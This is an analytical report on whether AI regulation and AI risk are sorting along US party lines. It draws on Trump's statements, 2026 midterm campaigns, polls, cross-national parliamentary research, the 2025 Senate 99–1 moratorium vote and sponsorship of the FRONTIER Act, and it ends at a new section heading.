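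Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI", according to the tabloid RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). MeriTalk, a trade publication, confirms in *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* that the administration uses the new name. On 6 November, three days after his party lost the midterm elections, Trump posted that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence".

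Researchers use "superintelligence" for something narrower, a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator who sits with the Democrats, wants to ban developing superintelligence in roughly that sense. Trump's post, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*, was about states that could become rich by attracting the industry, and was not a reply to Sanders. But someone who saw only the headlines would conclude that the president was for superintelligence and his opponents were against it. Polls that use the word from now on may partly measure what people think of Trump.

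Trump's position on data centres is clearer. On 31 August he said that communities that opposed them would end up "backwards and poor" (Herrington, 2026, *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up 'Backwards'*). He also promised that data centres would make places "successful and rich" (ABC News, 2026, *'Let Data Reign'*). Other Republicans had been less consistent. On 20 August the progressive outlet Common Dreams published *GOP Accused of Trying to 'Pull Wool Over the Eyes'* (2026), in which critics said the party was changing its message because it had noticed how unpopular the AI industry's agenda was. If Republican candidates hoped to blur the difference between the parties before the election, Trump made that harder.

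### Democrats campaign on AI before agreeing on a policy

The Democrats will not write a new platform until their 2028 convention. Until then, the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the party between conventions, can pass only nonbinding resolutions, according to Hindustan Times' *Democrats disagree over abolishing or reforming ICE at DNC meeting*. Members approved two conflicting resolutions on immigration enforcement at that summer meeting, so a DNC resolution isn't always a reliable guide to what the party thinks.

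In April 2026 the DNC's resolutions committee considered the AI industry only as a source of campaign money and took no position on AI risk. Reports differ on what it approved. Jewish Insider's *DNC resolution criticizing AIPAC involvement in primaries voted down in committee* (2026) states that the committee backed a measure against "dark money" (political spending by undisclosed donors) that singled out the AI and cryptocurrency industries. ABC News' *DNC votes down ‘dark money’ resolution singling out AIPAC* states that the measure named no groups. Citing Politico, Newsmax's *Dems Avoid Taking Stance on Israel, AIPAC* (2026) reports that members rejected a separate resolution about AI and cryptocurrency spending and also cut language from the general one. The most likely explanation is that Jewish Insider described the draft. The DNC's chair, Ken Martin, called the result a "blanket repudiation"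 that avoided going through industries one by one.

Campaigners were less cautious. In late October a Democratic group called Tomorrow Together began spending $4 million on advertisements against four House Republicans: Derrick Van Orden in Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani in Arizona, Rob Bresnahan in Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett in Michigan. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) reports that the advertisements attacked them for a vote in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The group chose this attack because its polling suggested that voters objected more to efforts to block state rules than to data centres.

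The Senate had voted 99–1 to remove the ten-year ban, with even the ban's chief sponsor, the Republican Ted Cruz, in favor of removal. Tomorrow Together was therefore presenting as Republican policy something that nearly every Republican senator had voted to abandon. This had some basis, since Trump later pursued a similar aim by executive order, but it also illustrates how parties can look further apart than their voting records suggest. In Carmines and Stimson's account of race, voters have to notice a difference between the parties before they sort, and an advertisement can draw attention to such a difference.

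At least three of the four targets lost. The Indian Express's *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) reports that Rebecca Cooke beat Van Orden and JoAnna Mendoza beat Ciscomani, and Paige Cognetti defeated Bresnahan. These results can't show that the advertisements changed any votes, because Republicans the campaign had not targeted also lost, including Bryan Steil in Wisconsin and Zach Nunn in Iowa, and Democrats won every competitive House race in Pennsylvania.

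Democrats who may run for president have also been talking more about technology. *Democrats audition the AI backlash for 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes an analysis of 21 possible candidates, including Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Kamala Harris, Pete Buttigieg and Jon Ossoff. The research firm Upswing collected nearly 30,000 X posts and 3,868 press releases from 1 January to 15 October 2026. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the press releases, where only jobs and the economy came up more often.

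Upswing did the analysis for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation. It counted mentions of technology in general, and many were about data centres or banning phones in schools, which have little to do with losing control of AI. It also left out Republicans, who may have been talking about technology more too. The analysis is good evidence that ambitious Democrats think the subject will help them, but weak evidence that they have moved away from Republicans.

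### What the winners promised

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 by 1 December, and they will control the Senate by 56 to 44. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. Lau and colleagues think voters gave Congress a mandate to act on AI. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era* (2026) instead describes a campaign about the cost of living and corruption. That seems closer to the truth, since Democrats did well almost everywhere, whatever the local candidates had said about AI.

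Within days of their win, Democrats were preparing legislation on both AI systems and data centres, according to a Reuters report carried in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The proposals include independent safety assessments of advanced systems, clearer rules on when companies are liable for harm, and protection against higher electricity bills. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts also joked about the large number of subpoenas to come.

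Some Democrats want much more. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said the party's priority on its first day in control should be to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the House progressives, endorsed this in one word. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants an independent agency that could enforce rules on AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. Sanders plans several bills, including his proposed ban on superintelligence.

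Democratic leaders have committed to less. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, said in September that Congress must "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). He has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against one because it would take work from them. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer has not said whether he wants one. *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (ABC News, 2026) describes an unnamed group that, ten days after the election, was still looking for ways for the party to meet voters' concerns before 2028.

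Trump can veto whatever the Democrats pass. Shortly before the election he said he would become "Mr. Veto", but that he and the Democrats would probably make deals at some point. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so if everyone votes, the Democrats will need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### Republicans who disagree with Trump

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has gone furthest, introducing a bill to make AI developers and operators liable for harm. In 2025, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal also proposed that the Energy Department evaluate advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control. Support for states' rights would not explain either proposal, because both would create new federal duties.

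Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee is a less clear case. She led the effort to take the ban on state AI laws out of the 2025 budget bill, but that December she proposed a national law that would replace state rules while adding protections for children and artists, which brought her much closer to Trump. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has been among the loudest Republicans calling for states to regulate AI, and he wanted to protect their power to do so. In June 2025, seventeen Republican governors signed a letter organized by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposing the federal ban.

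More dissent followed the midterms. In November Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, agreed to co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House with two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. More than two dozen members have joined. They plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions or an attacker compromises one. Another Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is working on a separate proposal with Beyer and Sara Jacobs, also a Democrat.

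Politicians risk very little by joining a caucus, just as they risked very little by voting for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. Agreement may already be breaking down over the FRONTIER Act, a bill on safety disclosures, audits and incident reporting that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Trahan has redrafted it so that stricter state laws would stay in force. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

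Republicans have broken with the administration most widely over sales of AI chips to China. In November Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that the administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers. Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries both support adding restrictions to the annual defence bill. But both worry that China will catch up, and someone with that worry may well oppose slowing American AI, so agreement on chips is poor evidence of agreement on AI risk.

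Republican lobbyists have begun to question Trump's argument too. Greta Joynes, who lobbies for technology clients, said in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) that the message about beating China had not resonated with voters where the party needed it to. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the pro-regulation super PAC network Public First with a Republican, predicts that politicians in both parties will have to take a critical stance on technology by 2028. If he is right, the parties will converge. Joynes and Carson both earn their living from technology politics and spoke just after a landslide, so neither claim deserves much weight.

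An issue can sort along party lines even when a few prominent politicians dissent. John McCain sponsored a climate bill, but Republicans in Congress later opposed such bills almost unanimously. Hawley and DeSantis will be stronger evidence that AI risk is staying unsorted if other Republicans join them against the president's wishes than if they keep dissenting alone.

### Democrats who are friendlier to the industry

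Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, signed a broad AI law in 2024 but expressed reservations publicly. On 14 May 2026 he replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new law removed many of the safety and testing requirements. Trump's Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had sued over the original, so Polis may have been avoiding a court fight as well as helping business.

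Jared Moskowitz of Florida won re-election to the House after Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded by AI investors and executives, spent more than $300,000 supporting him in the primary. The spending suggests that the industry expects to find him reasonable. It does not show what he thinks about AI risk, because outside groups can back a candidate without consulting him.

Democrats are also less united on data centres than their campaign suggests. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres in March 2026. By the end of October, New York was the only state that had passed its own moratorium, although Democrats controlled many other states.

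Most disagreement among Democrats is about how much to regulate. Whitesides and Beyer want safeguards that preserve American leadership, while Ansari wants a pause, but all three want new rules. Republicans disagree about whether the federal government should impose binding rules at all, and Trump says it should not. The parties have moved apart on regulation, but the evidence that they are splitting over loss of control is weaker. Progressive Democrats talk about that risk more, but Hawley talks about it too, and Trump has not argued that such fears are mistaken.

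### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Polls from the autumn of 2026 give different impressions of which party has the advantage on AI. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found no clear advantage for either party, but Rasmussen Reports gave Democrats a "significant advantage" in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*.

| Poll | Who answered | Result |
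|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times | US adults | About 40% trust neither party, nearly 20% trust both equally, and the rest split between the two |
| Rasmussen Reports, 16–17 and 20 September | 1,074 likely voters | Democrats have a "significant advantage" |
| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September, reported by Mills and Curi | Likely voters | More trust Democrats than Republicans to respond to AI |
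| Workbench Strategy for Tomorrow Together, reported by Curi | Voters in four swing districts | Democrats lead by 7 to 10 points on holding AI executives accountable |

Much of the difference probably comes from which answers the pollsters offered. AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither party or both equally, and about six in ten did. If, for example, 22% of voters prefer the Democrats on AI, 18% prefer the Republicans, and 60% give one of those other answers, the Democrats lead by 4 points. If a second pollster makes everyone choose, and the 60% split into 33% for the Democrats and 27% for the Republicans, the Democrats lead by 10 points, 55% to 45%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

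The samples differ too. AP-NORC interviewed adults, while the others focused on voters in a very good year for Democrats. Around the time of its AI poll, Rasmussen had Democrats 8 points ahead in its midterm forecast and also ahead on national security, an issue on which Americans have usually trusted Republicans more. A party that leads on national security in such a year would probably lead on AI too, even if voters knew nothing about its AI policy.

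Workbench Strategy asked about holding executives accountable, which is as much about standing up to business as about AI. It also worked for a group that was planning to attack Republicans on the subject. Its results cannot show the shift towards the Democrats that Curi suggests. Curi compares them with earlier polls that found Americans unsure whom to trust, but those were national figures from one pollster, while Workbench asked a different question in four districts. Showing a change over time would require asking the same question of the same kind of sample at two dates.

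Of these polls, AP-NORC's deserves the most weight on which party owns the issue, because it let people reject both parties. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten in each party thought neither was. Wright and colleagues found that partisans usually trust their own side, so half is a low share. The results suggest that many voters do not yet think of AI as their party's issue.

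Opinion of Trump is more settled, with 67% of adults in the same poll disapproving of his handling of AI. That share must include people who aren't Democrats, though an unpopular president tends to get poor ratings on most subjects. His unpopularity could drive sorting even if voters trust neither party more on AI. Voters who dislike him may become warier of AI because he promotes it, and his supporters may become less wary for the same reason.

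### A left-right divide in other countries

If AI divided parties only in the United States, the cause might be Trump or the country's two-party system. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, looked for party divisions over AI in speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress. They collected 1,514,950 speeches made between January 2023 and April 2026 and used word lists in many languages to find 19,411 that might concern AI. A language model then picked out 5,317 about AI and work and recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done.

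The researchers did not give the model each speaker's party, so it could not label a socialist as worried on the basis of party. On 538 speeches that a person had also classified, the model's labels matched the person's 97.8% of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. The model was somewhat less accurate on the speaker's attitude and proposed response.

Parties on the left and right gave AI and work similar amounts of attention, but they described AI very differently. Among radical left speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten presented AI as a threat to workers and fewer than a third presented it as an opportunity. (A speech could do both.) For liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right parties, between 80% and 86% of such speeches presented it as an opportunity and about a third as a threat. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about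 equally often, and Greens leaned towards threats.

The responses followed the same pattern, with the radical left mostly wanting to regulate or restrict AI and parties of the right mostly wanting to invest in it and speed its adoption. Social democrats also leaned towards investment. Across all parties, 55.2% of the responses that speakers mentioned were investment and adoption, 21.8% were regulation and restriction, 20.6% were training, and 2.3% were compensation for people who lose out.

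The most surprising case is the radical right, whose politicians talk about AI much as conservatives do, as a source of national strength. They have an obvious reason to attack it, since earlier research found that workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to vote for their parties. Chueri and Törnberg explain this by arguing that parties describe a new technology in terms they already use, such as competitiveness on the right and workers' rights on the left. Their explanation resembles O'Brian's view that new issues become attached to older divisions. It also suggests that a division over AI regulation could have opened in the United States without Trump, although his statements have made it more obvious.

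The study is a limited guide to AI risk. It covers AI and work, not loss of control or data centres, and about 36% of its "regulation" category concerned copyright and the protection of media and creative industries. Speeches about AI and work were well under 1% of the total in 2026, so most parties had hardly begun to argue about the subject. Because the study groups parties into seven families across all countries, its main results do not measure the distance between Democrats and Republicans.

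Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more enthusiastic about AI than opposition parties with similar politics, though the difference between left and right was larger. The Democrats have been in opposition since Trump took office in January 2025, which may explain some of the gap between the two parties on AI. In that case, the gap would narrow if a Democrat won the presidency in 2028 and became responsible for the economy and for competition with China.

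## Do votes in Congress on AI follow party lines?

Of two votes in Congress on much the same AI measure, one followed party lines and the other did not. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. The party difference score was 99.1, almost the highest possible. Forty days later the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, with a score of 1.9.

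The gap between the two votes overstates how much representatives and senators disagreed about AI. The House was voting on most of President Trump's domestic agenda, and the moratorium was a tiny part of it. The Senate was voting on a provision that its main supporter had already abandoned. Neither vote is a good measure of how far the parties disagree about AI, and the votes Congress has avoided are at least as informative.

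### A budget bill with a moratorium inside it

Republicans voted 215–2 for the budget bill, with one more voting "present", and Democrats voted 212–0 against it, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025). The House voted early the next morning, while still on its 21 May session. Excluding the "present" vote, 99.1% of Republicans and no Democrats voted yes.

No House member's vote on the "Big Beautiful Bill" seems to have depended on its moratorium on state AI regulations. Bloomberg Government's *Vulnerable House Members Arm Midterm Rivals With Trump Bill Votes* (2025) described the three Republicans who withheld their support as fiscal hawks from safe seats, and reported that every member who might face a close race stayed with their party. The Western Journal's *House Passes 'Big Beautiful Bill' by Narrowest of Margins* did not list Marjorie Taylor Greene,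 a Republican from Georgia, among the Republicans who failed to support the bill. Yet she celebrated that "humans are safe for now" when the Senate removed the moratorium, as quoted in The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

The House held eight recorded votes in that session, and all of them split almost perfectly along party lines. Every voting Democrat supported a motion to adjourn and every voting Republican opposed it, for a score of 100. The vote on the budget bill had the lowest score of the eight.

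A better comparison is the House vote of 3 July on the same budget bill without the moratorium. The bill passed 218–214. All the Democrats and two Republicans, Thomas Massie and Brian Fitzpatrick, voted against it, according to the Washington Examiner's *House hands Trump his July 4 victory*. The score was 99.1 both with and without the moratorium, so the May vote is useless as a measure of what members thought about state AI laws.

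It still became a party cue, because a Democratic group built its 2026 advertisements around it.

### The compromise that senators never voted on

The Senate had changed the House's outright ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Ted Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, who had objected to the ban. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) would have added 500 million dollars to a broadband programme. States that took any of the new money would have been barred for five years from enforcing laws restricting AI. The compromise exempted general laws, including those on children's safety online and the use of a person's name or likeness, if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

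The agreement collapsed a few hours before the vote. Cruz told the Senate that the agreement "would have passed easily" and that Trump had called it terrific, then withdrew it. He acknowledged that many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the subject and suggested removing the whole provision by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. The Senate held a roll call only because Blackburn asked for one.

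All 47 Democrats (counting the two independents who sit with them) and 52 of the 53 Republicans voted to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and he had been openly criticizing the bill for the harm he thought it would do to his state.

By then, a Republican who liked the moratorium had little reason to defend it. The compromise was gone, and voting for the original version would have upset governors and child safety groups without saving it. The 99–1 result shows that almost no senator wanted to be on record supporting a measure that was going to fail. It is much weaker evidence that almost none wanted to limit state AI laws.

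A vote on the compromise that night could instead have split the Senate along party lines. Suppose every Democrat had opposed the compromise, as they had opposed the moratorium. With three Republicans also against, the Senate would have tied 50–50, the vice president could have broken the tie in favour, and the score would have been 94.3. With five Republicans against, the compromise would have lost 48–52 and the score would still have been 90.6.

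Cruz may have exaggerated his support, since he had a strong reason to blame the failure on someone else. The Markup reported that a few Republicans opposed the moratorium over deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, and that with Democrats united against it, those few were enough to defeat it. But even by that account, most Republican senators were willing to accept some version of it.

Both sides also made arguments that had little to do with losing control of AI, so a senator could have agreed with either without having an opinion on whether advanced AI is dangerous. Cruz blamed China, Democratic politicians such as Gavin Newsom, and left-wing groups that he accused of wanting "woke AI". Blackburn argued that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass laws on new technology while states had protected children and performers.

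### How unusual is a 99–1 vote?

It was certainly unusual that night. The Senate was working through a long series of amendments to the budget bill, and most of the recorded votes around the AI amendment followed party lines:

| Amendment or motion | Yes–no | Democrats voting yes | Republicans voting yes | Party difference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More money for rural health care (Collins) | 22–78 | 4 of 47 | 18 of 53 | 25.5 |
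| Larger tax deduction for teachers, extended to home educators (Kennedy) | 54–46 | 1 of 47 | 53 of 53 | 97.9 |
| Send the bill back to committee over electricity prices (Wyden) | 47–53 | 47 of 47 | 0 of 53 | 100 |
| Remove tax credits for school scholarships (Hirono) | 50–50 | 47 of 47 | 3 of 53 | 94.3 |
| Lower drug prices and expand Medicare (Sanders) | 47–53 | 47 of 47 | 0 of 53 | 100 |
| **Remove the AI moratorium (Blackburn)** | **99–1** | **47 of 47** | **52 of 53** | **1.9** |
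| Keep tax credits for wind and solar power (Rosen) | 47–53 | 47 of 47 | 0 of 53 | 100 |

The Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment at 4:24 a.m. and by 4:37 was voting along party lines again, on wind and solar power, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). On AI, unlike clean energy, enough Republicans disagreed with their leaders to make the leaders give way, but Republicans had not become more willing to vote with Democrats in general.

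Over a whole Congress, lopsided votes are much more common. Lee (2026), in *Collective contributions to polarized voting*, measured the margin of victory in Senate roll calls and set the threshold for a strongly bipartisan vote at a lead of about 67 votes (84–16, for example). In 2021–23, strongly bipartisan majorities voted yes on 27% of roll calls and no on another 3%. In 1981–83, the figures were 41% and 13%. Such agreement has become rarer, but 30% of roll calls in 2021–23 still produced a majority so large that it must have included many members of both parties.

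That makes a single lopsided vote weak evidence that an issue has not sorted. The base rate covers all roll calls, including routine ones, so it probably overstates how often senators agree on a disputed policy. The 99–1 margin is also much wider than Lee's threshold. But the threshold measures only the size of a majority, and the collapse of Cruz's compromise explains the size of this one better than agreement about AI does.

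The vote deserves more weight than the Senate's 95–0 vote on the climate treaty in 1997. The 1997 vote only advised the president, while this one left states free to enforce their AI laws. A few Republicans also took a risk by opposing a provision that Trump supported. Their opposition is the best evidence of disagreement within the party, and it would have been equally good evidence if the final vote had been 53–47.

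### Preemption keeps coming back

House Republican leaders tried again to limit state AI laws within five months, which they probably would not have done if 52 Republican senators had really turned against the idea. In November 2025 the majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that they hoped to put a ban on such laws in the annual defence bill. Trump endorsed the plan the next day, while Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called it a "poison pill". *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) also quoted a civil rights advocate who noted that few other prominent Republicans had spoken up for the plan.

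The attempt failed without a recorded vote on it, and Trump turned to his December 2025 executive order instead. By March 2026, House leaders and the White House were planning to add preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

Republican leaders had chosen to attach preemption to a budget bill, a defence bill and a child safety package. A member who dislikes preemption will find it harder to oppose when it is attached to tax cuts or military pay. The tactic also makes votes hard to interpret, because a member who votes for the package could support preemption or merely tolerate it.

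### A bargain between three Democrats and three Republicans

In June 2026 three House Republicans and three House Democrats proposed a different approach that combined preemption with binding safety rules. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana supported it, as did the Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

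The draft would have placed its heaviest duties on developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that these companies would have had to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plans would also have had to cover the risk of a model getting around human oversight while the company used it internally. Violations could have cost a company up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that companies would have needed an outside audit twice a year and had to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate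 danger.

Days earlier, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Three House Republicans were proposing mandatory rules that dealt directly with loss of control when their president preferred voluntary ones. This is stronger evidence against partisan sorting than the 99–1 vote, although it involves far fewer lawmakers.

In return, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. Most of the state frontier AI laws that safety advocates value apply to developers. Trahan's office said the laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preempting them.

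The draft divided Democrats more visibly than it divided the two parties. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Ted Lieu of California, had previously led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte, so he is unlikely to have objected to working with Republicans in general.

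Critics and supporters had different reasons for their positions. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American labour unions, said states had to remain free to protect workers. Houchin argued that fifty sets of rules would help China overtake the United States. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported a trade group's estimate, based on the group's own assumptions, that preemption would improve federal finances by about 600 billion dollars through 2035, mostly because faster use of AI would raise tax revenue. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI safety, liked the draft's attention to loss of control but thought its protections were too weak to justify overriding the states.

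So someone very worried about AI could support or oppose the draft. If most Republicans supported it and most Democrats opposed it, the vote would have a high party difference score, but that would not show that Republicans were more worried about AI.

Opposition in the states crossed party lines too. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican. The lawmakers feared that technology companies would use the freeze in court to challenge a much wider range of state laws than intended.

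### From a ceiling to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight committees. On 23 July they introduced the main safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), again with three sponsors from each party. It would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and set their own conditions when buying AI.

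The bill was referred primarily to the Energy and Commerce Committee and secondarily to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Other parts of the package moved faster. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the Science Committee approved eleven bills in July, but the article also gave eleven as the total in the package, so the committee may have approved fewer. The approved bills dealt with matters such as research, which rarely force members to choose between their party and their view of AI risk.

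None of the approved bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who supports the safety provisions, said that day that he had not yet seen "a serious AI bill" come up for a vote there. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Despite months of negotiation over its contents, the package therefore had no House roll calls from which to calculate a party difference score.

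On 19 November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a new version with floor preemption. It would change the federal rules from a maximum to a minimum that states could exceed.

Suppose the federal rule gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, as the June draft did. The July version would bar a new state law with a three-day deadline, while the November version would allow it. A state law that allowed 30 days would give way to the federal deadline. Harder cases would be state laws that were stricter in one respect and more lenient in another, such as one with a three-day deadline but much smaller fines. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether the state or federal law was more protective, and the answer could determine how much of the state's law survived.

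The new version would protect state laws, and Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan also wants it to expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on by the start of December.

His absence could have two explanations. He might accept more safety duties for developers but insist that states must not add to them, which would make the dispute mainly about federal power. Or he might think the new duties themselves go too far, which would be evidence of a party divide over how to manage the risk. A vote on the whole bill could not distinguish these explanations, but votes on separate amendments on floor preemption and on self-improvement audits could.

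The election gave Trahan a reason to change the bill even if her opinions had stayed the same. In July she was in the minority and needed Republican help to get a bill through the House, but from January her party will be able to pass one without that help. The redraft also brings her closer to the Democrats who rejected the June draft. If other members respond the same way, AI bills will become more partisan because bargaining with the other party is less necessary, whatever happens to members' views of the danger.

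### Counting sponsors instead of votes

With so few usable votes, sponsorship is a reasonable second measure. Members can put their names to a proposal long before party leaders allow a vote on it, and they do so for that proposal alone, unlike a vote on a budget bill. The main proposals and groups compare as follows:

| Proposal or group | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment to remove the moratorium, July 2025 | Cantwell, Klobuchar, Kim | Blackburn, Murkowski |
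| Federal evaluation of advanced AI systems, 2025 | Blumenthal | Hawley |
| National moratorium on new AI data centres, March 2026 | Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders (independent) | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin |
| AI Safety and Innovation Caucus co-chairs, November 2026 | Whitesides, Beyer | Moran |
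| Outline of a separate AI bill, November 2026 | Jacobs, Beyer | Maloy |

The names for the 2025 amendment include three cosponsors listed separately in the Congressional Record, and those for the data centre moratorium are its two leading advocates. All the proposals for safety rules have support from both parties, but the data centre moratorium came from the left. Some parts of AI risk may therefore be sorting along party lines faster than others.

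But sponsorship shows only that some members of a party will take a position, not how common that position is. Sponsors are not a random sample of Congress, because someone who wants to call a bill bipartisan will look for partners in the other party. The FRONTIER Act's exactly equal split suggests that its sponsors did this. The bill's six sponsors make up 1.4% of the House. If 20 Republicans supported binding rules and 200 opposed them, Trahan could still have found three to join her.

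The same problem applies to the new caucus, whose members make up about 6% of the House. A vote on mandatory audits over Trump's objections would be a much harder test for its Republican members than joining was.

Changes in a bill's sponsors tell us more than the initial count, because its authors can recruit equal numbers from each party at first but cannot make them stay. If Peters and Subramanyam back Trahan's new version while Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin all refuse, a bill with three sponsors from each party will have become a Democratic bill in about half a year. If even one or two of the Republicans remain, the bargain will have held despite an election that gave Democrats a reason to abandon it.

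### Chips and the next defence bill

Congress is most openly bipartisan about sales of advanced AI chips to China. In November 2026 lawmakers circulated several proposals to tighten the rules through the defence bill for 2027. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. House leaders of both parties want some restrictions in the final bill.

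Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned in November during a scandal over national security, and the company reinstated him after Trump lobbied its board. According to Lau and colleagues, Trump's involvement strengthened the bipartisan effort in Congress. Republicans who support that effort are opposing a policy closely associated with their own president, which takes more commitment than joining a caucus.

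The parties' agreement has limits. Senate Democrats have promised to investigate both the administration and Nvidia, and House Democrats are looking into whether investments linked to the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions. Republicans could support tougher controls but still resist hearings that might embarrass Trump. If the coming year brings angry hearings and few votes, the subject may look more partisan than the legislation is.

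A defence bill would also combine many measures in a single vote. Congress normally passes one every year with support from both parties, for reasons that have little to do with semiconductors. If the 2027 bill included chip controls and passed by a wide margin, its low party difference score would be as misleading as the high score on the House budget bill. Negotiations over whether to include the controls, or a vote on a separate amendment to remove them, would reveal more about where the parties stand on them.

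### What a cleaner vote would look like

The most useful vote would be a recorded one on a separate bill that imposed safety duties on developers and left state laws alone. Members would then decide whether the duties were worth imposing, without also deciding on a budget or the powers of the states. Trahan's floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand, comes closer than anything the House considered in 2025, but members could still oppose it because it leaves those laws in force.

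From January, Democrats will choose what reaches the floor of both chambers, which could change the scores even if no member changes their mind. Lee found that voting in the Senate grew more polarized mostly because the chamber held fewer votes of the kind that attract bipartisan coalitions. If Democratic leaders schedule votes on a ban on superintelligence before votes on incident reporting, the scores will probably be higher than in the opposite order.

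A bill with a high party difference score could still have enough Republican support to become law. Suppose every House member voted on a bill setting safety rules, and all 259 Democrats and 31 Republicans supported it. That would be enough to override a veto. With about 18% of Republicans in favour, the party difference score would be roughly 82, higher than for the House climate bill of 2009.

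## Do state legislatures split by party over frontier AI bills?

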